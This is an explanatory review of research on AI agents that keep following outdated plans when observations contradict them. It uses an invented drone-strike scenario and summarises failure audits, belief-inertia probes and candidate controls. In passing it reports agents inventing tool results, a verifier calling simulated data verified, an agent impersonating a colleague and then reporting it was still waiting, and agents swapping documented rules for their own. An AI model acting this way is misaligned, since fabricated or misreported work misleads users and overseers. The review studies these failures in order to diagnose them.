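# AI agents that keep following an outdated plan when observations contradict it

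## What counts as persisting with a stale plan

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. The model chooses an action, software executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing again, until the task ends. Most tasks worth giving to an agent take many steps, so agents tend to settle on a plan early. Every plan rests on assumptions, and some turn out to be false while the agent is still working. Often the agent notices and changes its plan. An agent persists with a stale plan when it keeps following the plan even though the text it reads before each step shows that an assumption is false.

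### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a text containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.

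Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, reruns the tests, and reports that it has finished once they pass. Each result shapes the next action, as it should. Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no default limit on turns or spending, so unless a developer adds one, a run normally lasts until the model decides it has finished.

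An agent's *context* is the text its model reads before each step, and its *harness* is the software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four elements: the agent loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and control mechanisms (limits, checks) that work whether or not the model obeys instructions. An *observation* is anything the agent receives from the world after it starts, such as a tool output, an error message, a report or a new message from the user.

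The context mostly grows at the end. Codex keeps the existing text word for word and adds new text after it, so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. When something changes during a run, such as the working folder, Codex where possible appends a message with the new value instead of editing the old message. The context then contains both values, and the model has to work out that the later one applies. Similarly, a result that undermines the plan doesn't rewrite it. The model has to update the plan itself, using a tool that Codex provides.

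A bit of notation from Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, makes the point more exactly. The choice of each new action looks like this:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the record of all reasoning, actions and observations up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which maps a goal and a record to a choice. The notation has no separate symbol for the plan or for what the agent currently believes. The plan is part of $\tau$, in whatever the agent wrote when it made the plan, alongside everything that has happened since.

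*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that agents' central defect is the lack of a running summary of history that updates as evidence comes in, and that no amount of reasoning over a raw log can replace one. This seems too strong a description of how agents behave in practice. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors. Recovery took a median of two steps in one set of desktop and browser tasks and three in a set of web tasks. On the first set, the recovery rate also rose between model generations, from 45.6% of errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents with only a log often do revise. Relying on a log makes it possible for an agent to keep following a plan after its assumptions no longer hold, but whether that happens depends on the model and the case.

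### A bridge, a ford and a deadline

In an invented case, an agent in a military headquarters has orders to keep two drones over a bridge and prepare a strike recommendation, to stop an armoured column crossing before 06:00. It plans to hold the drones in position, watch the bridge, draft the recommendation and improve it as footage comes in. At 03:40 a report arrives that the column has crossed at a ford to the north, and at 04:05 the drone feed shows civilians on the bridge, but the agent keeps refining the recommendation.

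Something has clearly gone wrong, but several different failures could produce the same behaviour. An agent persists with a stale plan when all of these hold:

1. The plan rests on an assumption.
2. The assumption is now false.
3. An observation that counts against the assumption is in the agent's context.
4. The agent continues as if the assumption were true.

The bridge agent's plan assumes that the column will use the bridge. The column used the ford, and the 03:40 report is in the agent's context, but the agent is still working on a strike against the bridge. The 04:05 footage contradicts a different assumption, that a strike on the bridge would hit the column and nobody else. The agent probably never wrote that assumption down. Unwritten assumptions are awkward because no line of the plan openly conflicts with the footage.

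Whether a plan's assumption is false depends on the world, not on the agent's evidence. Suppose the scouts had mistaken a second column for the first, which was still heading for the bridge. An agent that carried on would not be persisting with a stale plan, though it might well be careless if it never checked. The failure is therefore easier to identify afterwards, when someone knows where the column went, than at 03:41.

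The contradicting observation must be in the agent's context. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version left out the ford report, the agent would no longer have it, and any error from then on would be due to the summary. The agent doesn't have to have mentioned the report, though. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) sort contradicting evidence into four categories: the agent used it, acknowledged it without acting on it, had it in its input but never mentioned it, or never saw it. The second and third categories fit the definition. In that study, 68 of the 95 failed runs contained contradicting evidence of some kind before the failure.

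An agent can acknowledge that the world has changed and still persist with a stale plan, if it commits to an answer that the change rules out. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographic questions while the world changes, distinguishes having information from using it as a condition on a decision. The bridge agent, for example, could mention the ford in the background paragraph of its recommendation and still recommend striking the bridge.

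An agent can also persist with a stale plan by waiting. In a run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations in the record showed evidence of the mistake. This is an edge case, because a stale plan rests on an assumption that was true, or at least reasonable, when the agent made the plan, and here nobody had ever asked Turner anything. But after sending the message, the agent behaved in the same way as an agent following a stale plan, because it kept acting on a belief despite having evidence against it.

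### Failures that look the same from outside

The simplest lookalike is an agent that never received the contradicting observation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps writing database queries from an old snapshot of the tables after someone has renamed the columns. It never looks at the tables again, so it has no observation to ignore. The bridge agent would be in the same position if the ford report had got stuck in another unit's inbox. Better reasoning about the context wouldn't help either agent, because the database agent needs to check the tables again and the bridge agent needs a working message system. The paper also gives an example that meets all four conditions. An agent is reorganising files while a background process moves the folders. It gets "File not found" errors, treats them as a temporary glitch, and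 keeps placing files according to a folder layout that no longer exists.

Drift is the opposite of persisting with a stale plan, because the agent stops following an instruction that is still valid. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes deleting an index there. Wang, Bai and colleagues class this as forgetting, although the instruction is still in the context. A remedy for either failure could plausibly worsen the other. Repeating the original orders before every step ought to help an agent that drifts, but it would also direct the bridge agent back to the bridge when it needs to consider the ford.

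Knowing defiance is harder to separate from persistence with a stale plan. A defiant agent understands that the correction applies and decides not to follow it, but its behaviour may look the same, and the transcript may not show which occurred. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs. In the most common failure, at 25%, the agent substituted its own rule for one the project documented, then defended its rule through repeated submissions. "Defended" suggests that these agents knowingly overruled the documented rule, but an agent can defend a rule without having weighed the alternative. One rough test would be to restate the correction in plain terms and see whether the agent changes course. If the bridge agent drops the strike as soon as someone writes "the column is north of the river, so why the bridge?", it had probably failed to connect the report to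 the plan. If it acknowledges the point and still argues for the strike, the problem is one of obedience or goals and calls for a different response.

### Action, plan and purpose

So far, "stale" has covered any plan that rests on a false assumption. That assumption may undermine the next action, the plan as a whole, or its purpose. In the first case, the next action will not work. In the second, every step will work, but the steps will no longer lead to the goal. In the third, the agent can still reach the goal but has no reason to.

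Researchers in automated planning drew most of this distinction well before language-model agents existed. Lascarides's University of Edinburgh lecture *Planning and acting in the real world* separates action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks the rest of the plan as well. A system with only action monitoring "executes everything until actual failure". Plan monitoring catches problems earlier, but it takes the goal as fixed.

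Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, add the missing check on whether the reason for a goal still holds. Their agent plays the video game Minecraft and has to collect wood. When its health drops unexpectedly, it considers possible causes, such as a nearby skeleton archer or a hidden arrow trap, and adopts the goal of removing one of them. It also monitors the hypothesis behind that goal. If it concludes that there is no skeleton, it abandons the goal of removing it, even if its plan would have worked. A plan monitor can't detect this change because the reason for the goal isn't part of the plan.

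Small changes to the bridge example pull the levels apart:

| What goes stale | News at 03:40 | Result of the next tool call | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | One drone has lost its data link | An error message | Restore the link or rely on the other drone |
| The plan | The column has turned towards the ford but has not yet crossed | Normal footage of the bridge | Move the drones to the ford |
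| The purpose | The two sides have agreed a ceasefire | Normal footage of the bridge | Stop and tell the officer in charge |

Only the lost data link produces an error. The drone software has no information about the column's route or the ceasefire, so it returns footage as usual.

Experiments support the first row. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) reports results from a text game in which agents search connected rooms for a coin. In 809 planning rounds, agents that planned aggressively ended up in a different room from the one named in their plan. In 805 of these, the game rejected an action later in the same plan, which exposed the mistaken assumption.

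Agents also respond far better to explicit errors than to faults that produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into agents' tools across 1,920 trials with six models. Agents reacted as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time when they saw an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when they saw a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems that did not exist 26.8% of the time, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar difference. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused outright, but they invented a result in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data.

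These experiments involved broken tools, but an agent can follow a stale plan with tools that work. Applying the results to stale plans is therefore an inference. It seems safe, because a broken tool's wrong value gives the agent an error to notice, while the footage of the bridge is accurate. Stale actions also don't always produce a visible error. The database agent with the old snapshot may write a query that runs but returns the wrong numbers.

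Information about a plan or its purpose usually reaches an agent as ordinary content. In the *DynaRev* benchmark (2026), users revise their goals while a web agent is working, and the revision reaches the agent as a message before its next step. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) describes agents that "naively continue" after such a revision and answer a question the user has abandoned. The robot toolkit in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) could pause a request to bring Bob a bottle until the robot had located Bob, and then resume it, but it had no general way to recognise that a task had become unnecessary. The paper recommends recording the desired outcome separately from the requested operation. Armies have long done this with the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for.

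In the original bridge example, every action still works. The drones hold their position, the video arrives and the document saves. But the plan became stale when the column took the ford, because a strike on the bridge can't stop a column that didn't use it. The plan's purpose, preventing the crossing, can't be achieved by moving the drones to the ford either, because the column is already across. The civilians at 04:05 are a separate reason against the strike, and would be one even if the ford report were mistaken. An agent that reconsiders only when a tool call fails would not reconsider here, and could recommend striking a bridge that has civilians on it and no column.

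## Evidence the agent receives and does not use

The bridge agent could fail to use the ford report in three ways. It might never mention the report. It might mention the report ("the column has reportedly crossed to the north") but keep drafting. Or it might accept that the column is across the river, say so if asked, and still submit the strike recommendation.

In each case the ford report is *unused evidence*, meaning a contradicting observation that the agent received and did not act on. Drawing attention to the report might help an agent that never mentioned it, but an agent that already believes the report needs a different remedy. Transcripts show whether an agent mentioned a piece of evidence. Finding out what the agent believed requires a separate measurement, and there is less research on that.

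### Ninety-five failed runs

The most direct count of unused evidence comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose four categories of evidence appeared in the previous section. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and seven come from a mixed collection called MAD. The Who&When runs used either Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, or CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of named experts. For each run, an annotator read the whole transcript, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and recorded whether anything before the failure contradicted that error.

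In 41 of the 68 runs that contained evidence against the plan, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs, which failed anyway. In the remaining run, presumably no agent saw the evidence.

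In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error, so the agent was wrong from the start rather than following a stale plan. That leaves at most 36 runs in which the world, or the agent's knowledge of it, changed after the error. The number is probably lower, because a quarter of all the errors were fabrications, such as a made-up lookup result.

A deviation was flagged in 29 runs: by the agent at fault or its orchestrator in 17, by a tool or verifier in 9, and by another agent in 3. In 14 more runs, an agent voiced a doubt ("please verify") and nobody followed it up. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so the agent fell back into the same loop in a different form. The bridge agent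 would be doing this if it noticed that its drafts weren't improving and moved a drone to get a better view of the bridge.

Zero successes out of 34 is a likely result because the sample contains only failed runs. A response that removed the wrong belief might well have rescued the run, which would then have been excluded. For the same reason, the sample is likely to contain few runs in which agents acted on the evidence. Duan and colleagues, who studied errors rather than failed runs, found that agents recovered from about half of the errors.

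Crashes also complicate the count, because some agents might have used the contradicting evidence if they had been able to continue. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs in the sample, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Contradicting evidence was also most common in Magentic-One runs, appearing in 90% of them, compared with 64% of CaptainAgent runs.

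The annotator was a language model, Claude, working from a written protocol with a fresh instance for each transcript. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no check of its labels against human annotators. They did compare where it placed the original error with the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked in the Who&When runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. This gives some support for its labels of where the errors began, but doesn't test the judgement that matters most here, which is whether an agent used the evidence.

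### Controls that might have caught the errors

For each error, the annotator also judged which controls would have detected it and reached the part of the system it had corrupted. Several controls could qualify for one run, and the annotator marked the most direct one.

| Control | Runs where it was the most direct | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 11 | 70 (74%) |
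| Task contract fixing the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 17 | 64 (67%) |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 17 | 41 (43%) |
| Rules for stalling and stopping | 14 | 38 (40%) |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 20 | 36 (38%) |
| Human review | 0 | 31 (33%) |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 3 | 30 (32%) |
| Tests of the finished work | 8 | 20 (21%) |
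| Coordination rules between agents | 4 | 18 (19%) |
| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | 1 | 4 (4%) |
| Checkpoint and restore | 0 | 1 (1%) |

The judge comes first almost by definition, because the annotator had found contradicting evidence in 72% of runs and a judge defined as reading such evidence would reach roughly that share. A real judge might not notice what the agent missed, especially if it runs on the same model and reads the same text.

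Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because it would have blocked the fabrications. An agent that may store only sourced claims can't store an invented one. Recording sources would do less for the bridge agent, whose belief about the column's route came from a good source that later went out of date. Re-checking the environment fits that case better.

Checkpoints do badly because saving the agent's state does nothing to detect errors. Even with perfect detection, restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the error came from the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

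All of this comes from judging transcripts. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place, so the table is better read as a list of things to try than as a ranking of what works.

### Belief inertia

A transcript can show that an agent ignored an observation, but not what the agent believed after reading it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agents' beliefs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which agents do chores. In their opening example, an agent looking for a knife reads that there is one on the table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere.

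To measure a belief, they paused the agent, added a yes-or-no question to its history (such as "Is the key currently in the box?") and read off the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. With $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$ and $q_v$ for the question about some fact $v$, the raw belief is the difference between the two scores:

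$$s(h_t, q_v) = \ell_{\text{yes}}(h_t, q_v) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h_t, q_v)$$

Some questions draw a "yes" or a "no" whatever the history contains. To remove this bias, the researchers asked the same question with an empty history, $h_\emptyset$, and subtracted the result:

$$\beta(h_t, q_v) = s(h_t, q_v) - s(h_\emptyset, q_v)$$

This is the debiased belief value. It is positive if the history pushes the model towards "yes" and negative if it pushes towards "no". Finally, they multiplied it by $y_v$, which is $+1$ when the true answer is "yes" and $-1$ when it is "no":

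$$A(h_t, v) = y_v\,\beta(h_t, q_v)$$

A positive $A$ means the belief is correct, and its distance from zero is a rough measure of confidence. In an invented example, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 5, so the raw belief is $-3$. With an empty history the difference is $-1$, and subtracting it gives a debiased value of $-2$. If the key is in the box, $A$ is also $-2$, and the agent is wrong.

The probe seems to measure something real. In a test on 100 sampled cases, it agreed with the agent's next thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes".

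For the main experiment, the researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had neglected a new observation. Some of the agents had learned by imitating expert runs and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. In each case, the researchers measured the belief three times:

1. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view.
2. After the agent acted, but before it saw the result, the value was strongly negative. The agent had become confident of something false.
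3. After the agent saw the result, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

They call this *belief inertia*, meaning that the agent keeps a false belief after an observation contradicts it. The second measurement is surprising because the agents formed the false belief before any evidence came back, apparently by predicting the outcome of their action, and the prediction then outweighed the result. This inertia occurs within a single step, so long commitment to a plan can't explain it.

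Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases even when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which included the contradicting observation. A crowded context therefore does not explain it either.

The third measurement can show only a limited amount because the researchers chose cases in which the agent had neglected the observation, so it was largely expected that the agent's belief would still be wrong afterwards. The timing of the false belief and the effect of correcting it are more informative.

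For that test, they added a true description of the environment after the observation in the same cases. The agents' beliefs became correct on average, and their success rate rose markedly. The researchers conclude that these agents could reason well enough and failed mainly because they did not update their beliefs. That is plausible, but the description may also have helped in other ways, such as by supplying facts the agent hadn't yet discovered. Repeating the original observation in the same position would have been a useful control.

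### Estimate, verify, update

To address this, Wang, Leong and colleagues have the agent write out three steps before each action. It *estimates* what its last action should have led to, *verifies* that estimate against the observation, and *updates* a short summary of the world. The summary carries over to the next step and largely replaces the full history. The bridge agent would have to write something like "I expected the column to approach the bridge. The report puts it across the river at the ford. This contradicts my expectation. The column is now north of the river."

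Small models trained to use the method improved greatly, while a much stronger model that was only prompted to use it improved slightly. The table shows success rates on tasks that were not used to train the small models, in ALFWorld and two similar simulations, VirtualHome (household activities) and ScienceWorld (school science).

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
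| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |

On the more familiar set of 140 ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek's gain was 0.7 percentage points, or one task. The gain was larger, between 4 and 8 points, when DeepSeek acted without writing any reasoning. Ordinary reasoning before each action may therefore already provide much of the method's benefit.

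The method's three-step structure seems to add something beyond extra thinking. DeepSeek solved 49.8% of ALFWorld tasks with the three steps. When the researchers told it to reflect several times instead, it solved 46.3% and used more words. The written summary also explains only part of the gain. MEM1, a rival method that condenses the history but makes no comparison with expectations, reached 64.9% on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, against 70.8% for the full method.

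In the paper's formula, the new observation is already an input when the agent writes its "estimate" of what it expected. The agent is therefore reconstructing an expectation after seeing the result, and could easily adjust it to fit. Making the agent commit to a prediction before the tool runs would be stricter.

### Runs not chosen for failure

If successful runs contain as much ignored evidence as failed ones, then ignoring evidence may not be what makes runs fail. Checking this requires samples that include successes, so a collection of failures can't settle it, and neither can 100 cases chosen because the agent neglected something.

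*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) in two harnesses across eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required inquiry, such as working out which ions are in an unknown solution.

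The researchers sampled 626 transcripts, balanced across models and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and marked how they were connected. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. In 68% of transcripts, the agent collected evidence and never used it. Evidence against a hypothesis led to a revised one in only 26% of transcripts.

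The 68% figure means only that the agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. The pattern also covers any unused result, even one that contradicted nothing, so a redundant check that the agent never mentions again would count.

The figures for individual models show how little this number says about stubbornness:

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
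|---|---|---|---|
| Collected evidence and never used it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude wasted evidence most often and also revised its hypothesis most often. It made more tool calls than the other two models, so it had more results to leave unused. The last row comes closest to measuring unused evidence as defined here, and its rates are far below 68%. The 26% figure is also an imperfect measure, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. N.M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. That overstates the results, since the best model revised a hypothesis in two out of every five transcripts.

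The labels have better support than those in the 95-run study. Three experts reviewed the model's annotations of 25 transcripts and agreed with its labels on 95.7% of items. However, they were reviewing existing labels, and it is easier to approve a label than to arrive at the same one independently.

Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that better harnesses alone can't fix the problem. In their statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of harness for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose harnesses, and neither made the agent check results against its expectations. The results from "estimate, verify, update" suggest that a harness that does this could help more, at least with weaker models.

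### Failing to see the contradiction

The AI scientists study could not establish what the agent should have concluded from each piece of evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in an environment where this was known. Each agent studies an invented organism with 20 genes, in which either one gene is stuck on or off or a signal is always on. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and see how three visible traits respond. It then has to name the fault and propose a repair. Because the researchers knew the hidden gene network, they could calculate whether each experiment distinguished the true fault from others that fitted the original symptoms.

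Across seven models, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of the relevant sessions but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of them. A median of 16 further experiments followed, so the agents had plenty of time to use the result. In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result favoured the true fault, but 14 experiments later the agent still named G008 as the fault. The agent's repair worked anyway, so checking only the outcome would have missed the mistake.

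The 91% probably overstates how often agents had evidence against their own diagnosis, because an experiment counted if it separated the true fault from any plausible rival, even one the agent had never considered. But these sessions were not selected for failure, so the gap between 91% and 30% is more informative than the count from the 95 runs.

To find out where the reasoning broke down, the researchers then cut each of 43 real session records just before the diagnosis and gave them to all seven models with varying amounts of help. When the models received two candidate causes and the result that each predicted for every experiment, they chose correctly in 88–100% of cases, even with the decisive result buried in the log. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%. In a simpler test, with a single decisive result and the predictions spelled out, the models almost always dropped a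 hypothesis that the result contradicted.

So these models could find the evidence and would revise their beliefs, but they struggled to work out what each explanation predicted. Without those predictions, an agent can't tell when a result contradicts an explanation. This failure differs from belief inertia. The agent that overlooked the knife had nothing to work out, because the observation gave the knife's location. The bridge agent needs to make a short inference, that a strike on the bridge can't stop the column if it has crossed at the ford. A real headquarters would often need to make longer ones. Writing down an expectation before looking at the result should help most in such cases, if the agent can work out the right one.

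Prior knowledge can also keep agents from using evidence they are able to read. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the data in biology tasks so that it pointed to the opposite answer. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs. That rose to 93% when the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless labels, which kept the agents from drawing on what they already knew about the genes.

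An agent can handle some evidence well and other evidence badly in the same run. In a particle physics task described in *Position* (2026), all five agents were given a false claim and rejected it because their data contradicted it. One of them then defended its choice of measurement by citing a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own data gave 6.73 nanoseconds.

### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

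An agent can also read the evidence correctly and fail to act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested this with agents that search for information to answer questions. The agents were good at recognising useless search results, but even after judging five in a row useless, they rarely stopped searching to answer. Most did so on at most 0.4% of questions, and Qwen3-32B, the largest model named, did so on 6%. Overestimating the value of another search may explain some of this, and Qwen3-8B did overestimate it. But Qwen2.5-7B kept searching even though it overestimated the value of answering straight away.

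These are small models. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as issuing refunds. When given a fixed description and a proposed action, these two models correctly judged whether to allow the action, block it or wait in 94–98% of cases. They succeeded in only 59–66% of interactive tasks where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly separate how well the models judge from how well they act. Many of the failures came from stopping the investigation too early or acting before the evidence was in. Once agents had the evidence they needed, they usually carried out single actions correctly. For current models, failing to obtain evidence may be a bigger problem than failing to use it, at least in office tasks like these.

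Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside individual decisions. Their agent, running on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moves around a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs in two ways, by asking it questions and by decoding its internal activations. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. Combining the decoded beliefs with these values gives a *belief-action gap*:

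$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the decoded belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the value the agent seems to place on that state. The first term is the expected value of the best action under this belief, and the second is the expected value of the action the agent took. The gap averaged 0.467 when the agent had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its actions closer to its beliefs. The decoded beliefs became less precise during reasoning, so more precise beliefs about the grid don't explain the improvement.

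In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, it had correctly said, when asked directly, that the way was blocked, and it still chose that direction. The model's preferred action changed 682 times during the reasoning that the researchers tracked, and only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with any of its answers about the grid switching between correct and incorrect.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Three failures chosen for study can't show how often such failures occur. The researchers asked about the walls in separate queries, so the model may have worked out the answer when asked without having used it in the decision. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's actions after reasoning. The model also saw the whole current grid at every step, with no record of earlier steps, so it had no earlier plan to keep following.

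In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues gave the model something like an old plan. They showed it one grid, followed by the opening part of its reasoning about a different decision, and then made it choose. It gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the action that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13–0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown. This held even when the borrowed text was only the first tenth of the reasoning. The model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning, although the correct grid was in its context.

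## Attachment to what came early in the context

The borrowed reasoning in the grid experiment was about a different decision, so it should not have affected what the model did, but it usually determined it. Something similar can happen in an ordinary run. An agent is attached to early context when a fact or guess from early in the run influences later steps more than it should, given what the agent now knows.

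Early text often should influence what an agent does. The bridge agent's orders came first, and most of them still apply at 05:00. To demonstrate attachment, an experiment has to show that an agent with the early text performs worse than one with the same facts but without that text.

Attachment could arise in at least three ways. The bridge agent might guess at the start that the column will use the bridge, and by its third draft treat the guess as something it was told. Its early drafts might contain mistakes that make further mistakes more likely. Or the harness might shorten the context, keeping the plan to strike the bridge and dropping the ford report.

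### Guesses that become premises

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. One arithmetic problem opened with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages gave the number of snowballs Jay makes per hour, his target of 60 and the rate they melt. A model that answers before the last message has to assume something about the melting.

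Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of the whole-instruction score, so the splitting itself lost little information.

A follow-up on four of the tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation:

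| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces, one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

GPT-4o solved 90.9% of tasks when it got all the information in one message, but 76.6% when it got the same information piece by piece and then all together in a final message. The earlier messages seem to have lowered its score by about 14 percentage points, even though they gave it extra chances to answer.

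Laban and colleagues think that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on them. On code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when the models answered, so the problems the models answered early may have differed in other ways. Correct programs were also 27% longer after piecemeal conversations, which gives the explanation some further support because leftovers from earlier guesses would make programs longer.

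*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that a tentative early answer is often reasonable, and that the simulated users were unusually passive because they never corrected a wrong assumption. Rewriting the user's input to make the intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. This is a fair objection to the experiment as a model of conversation, but it makes the experiment more relevant to agents, because tool outputs and reports don't point out wrong assumptions either. The ford report, for example, gives the column's position but doesn't mention that the agent's plan assumed a different one.

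Recent text can also have extra influence. In a task where each message brought new documents to summarise, models favoured the first and last batches. By the eighth message, 20% of citations went to the newest documents and 8% to each of the second and third batches. If the same holds for agents, the ford report is most likely to change the plan just after it arrives, and less likely once twenty routine drone reports have followed it.

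Newer models have since replaced all 15 in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got about as lost as the others, so extra reasoning did not solve the problem at the time.

### The timing of decisive errors

Coding agents appear to treat their early guesses as established facts. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. A language model drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked them independently.

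The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise. In one run, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and built everything in the wrong place.

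Only 4.1% of decisive errors began with an agent continuing despite contrary evidence, so most began with an assumption the agent had not checked. Many agents then kept to a wrong diagnosis when problems appeared. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after recovery had become impossible.

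Zhao and colleagues also report that agents responded to an error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Recovery never becomes impossible in a successful run, so the agent presumably had the whole run to respond, while agents in failed runs often had only a dozen steps.

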